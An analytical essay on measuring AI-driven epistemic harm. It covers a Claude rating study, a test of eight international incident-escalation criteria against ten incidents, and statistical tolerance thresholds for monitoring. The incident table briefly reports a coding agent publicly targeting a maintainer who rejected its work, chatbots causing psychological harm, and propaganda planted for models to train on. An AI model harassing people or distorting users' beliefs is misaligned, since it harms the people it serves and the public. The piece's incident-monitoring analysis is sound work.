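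But the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed. Users may also have had fewer ordinary faults to report as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the sample.

The study is also limited to one company's chatbot, and it looks at each conversation separately, so it misses dependence that builds up over months. Claude itself rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since Claude could have rated every severe case as moderate and still met it. The researchers published their prompts, so other companies could repeat the measurement.

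Users gave the flagged conversations more thumbs-ups than average, including those in which they had adopted a false belief. A body that waited for complaints would therefore miss much of the harm.

All this is evidence of harm to individuals, some of whom ended relationships or confronted imagined conspirators, but not of a society-wide crisis. If people had 100 million conversations a day with chatbots like Claude, 0.076% would be 76,000, and a large country could have that many and still agree on who won an election. Ferrara describes an employee in Hong Kong who transferred company money after a faked video meeting. That was a serious fraud, but it reveals little about what everyone else believes. Better evidence of a crisis would be juries routinely rejecting genuine recordings, or large groups starting to disagree about facts they used to accept.

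### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether rules for reporting AI incidents would catch the incidents they are meant to. They used AI laws and rules from fields such as public health and finance to draw up eight criteria for when an incident needs an international response.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses? |
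| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together? |
| 5. Harm | Is the harm of a recognised kind, and is it at least Level 4 (severe) on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread | Do countries need to work together to contain it? |
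| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that others share? |

They then checked ten incidents against the criteria in order. Each received one of three results: "escalate" for international coordination, "alert" for sharing information, or "discard" if it needed no international response.

| Incident | Result |
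|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Claude to speed up espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
| Users of several chatbots suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
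| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's army reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence paid for AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda for AI models to train on | Escalate |

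The criteria worked well for severe incidents with a clear beginning and an obvious role for AI, such as the espionage. The Grok images and the psychological harm were harder to judge. One image or conversation was rarely serious enough to escalate, and nobody could say whether the harm from it would have happened without AI. Criterion 4 allowed the testers to judge many cases together, and both incidents then escalated.

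Even so, neither incident reached Level 4 in any single category of harm by the scale's numbers. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding those up. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended partly on judgement, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They also designed the criteria they were testing, and ten incidents are a small sample.

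The psychological harm exposed a problem that grouping cases doesn't solve. Gomez and colleagues call this harm a standing condition, meaning that it continues across many people with no discrete start, end or single incident. They class the gradual erosion of reliable information the same way. They say OpenAI reported that about 500,000 people a week, or 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Some of them would presumably have shown these signs without ChatGPT.

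Epistemic harm from AI crosses borders every day, so it always meets the criteria for international spread. If regulators treat that spread as a trigger, the alert will be permanent and soon meaningless, but if they don't, the harm will never trigger one. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act have the same weakness because they also rely on discrete incidents.

### Escalating on abnormal change

Gomez and colleagues borrow their remedy from finance, where firms expect some losses from fraud and escalate when losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI, developers and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, because OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential" overlap but don't match. Developers would then monitor those categories continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots. Regulators could set a baseline only after both steps, and could then escalate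 when the rate jumped, kept rising or crossed a limit. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that someone still has to define acceptable baselines.

Suppose a body checks 100,000 randomly chosen conversations each month for severe reality distortion, and the baseline is 76 cases, the rate in the Claude study. If cases are independent, the monthly count has a standard deviation of √76, or about 8.7. The body escalates if one month has more than 102 cases, three standard deviations above the baseline, or if three months in a row each have more than 84, about one standard deviation above it.

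| True rate per 100,000 | Chance that a month has more than 102 cases | Average wait for three months in a row above 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 76 (no change) | 0.2% | 22 years |
| 95 (up by a quarter) | 22% | 4 months |
| 114 (up by half) | 86% | 3 months |

Together, the two rules would give a false alarm about once every 15 years. They would usually detect a 50% jump in the first month and a 25% rise within about four months. The body could then date the onset to the first high month. It would need wider tolerances for real cases, which would cluster because one person may have many such conversations.

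With much more data, statistics alone would set the tolerance too low, because even a small rise would stand out. Among 100 million conversations, the expected number of cases is 76,000, with a standard deviation of about 276, so a rise of just over 1% would be three standard deviations above the baseline. The body would have to judge how large a rise is harmful enough to matter. It would also need a fixed ceiling, because a moving baseline can rise along with the number of cases and hide a slow increase, as with drought.

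### Decline without an agreed healthy level

There is no agreed healthy level of trust or of reliance on AI. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes that a healthy knowledge ecosystem needs AI systems that are competent, falsifiable and "epistemically virtuous", together with tools for tracing and verifying information. These aims are sensible but don't translate into a number. The level of trust Americans had in the media in the 1970s is a doubtful standard too, because they had few ways to check its reporting.

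A tolerance avoids part of this problem because its reference period doesn't have to be a healthy one. The NBER committee dates declines in the economy without deciding how rich Americans should be. But if things were already bad in the reference period, the body would treat them as normal. In the Claude ratings data, troubling conversations became more common during 2025, so a baseline set that December might include much of the increase. A body could therefore date a worsening, as the NBER committee does, but unlike the IPC with famine, it would have no good basis for classifying a level as a crisis.

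### How much of the decline is due to AI

Even if trust or accuracy clearly fell, AI might not be the reason. Trust can also rise while AI text is spreading quickly, as it did in the year to September 2026, when Pew's measure of trust in national news rose by six points. AI may have little effect on trust in news, people surrounded by AI text may have gone back to newsrooms they knew, or politics may have outweighed any effect of AI.

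A body could date an epistemic crisis without naming its cause, just as the NBER committee can date a recession without saying what caused it. To blame AI, it would need to compare groups with different exposure to AI. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 32.8% of English-only pages, but on only 17.0% of pages with no English. If the accuracy of beliefs fell further in English-speaking countries than elsewhere after 2023, AI would be a plausible cause, although those countries also share news outlets and political quarrels. The body should probably date the decline first and investigate the cause afterwards. A regulator who wanted to use the finding to restrict AI companies would still need evidence that AI caused the decline.

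### Who would believe the finding

As trust falls, fewer people will believe a committee that announces that trust has collapsed. Anyone embarrassed by the finding could call the data fake, and AI makes that claim more plausible. Measurements of AI text already cause disputes that are hard to settle. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and Visokay and colleagues knew of no conclusive finding when they wrote.

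The body could publish its data and methods so that opponents could repeat the work, and set its tolerances before anyone knew whom the result would embarrass. This would help persuade people willing to check, but would do little to persuade those who no longer believe any evidence.

Setting up the body early would also help. In September 2026, 81% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans still had at least some trust in local news, according to Pew. Pew Research Center's *Majorities in Both Parties Say Media Criticism Keeps Politicians in Check* (2026) reports that 89% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans held the view described in its title. A body created while people still agree this much has some chance of being listened to. One created after a collapse might get the date right, but if hardly anyone accepted its finding, the start of the crisis would remain in dispute.
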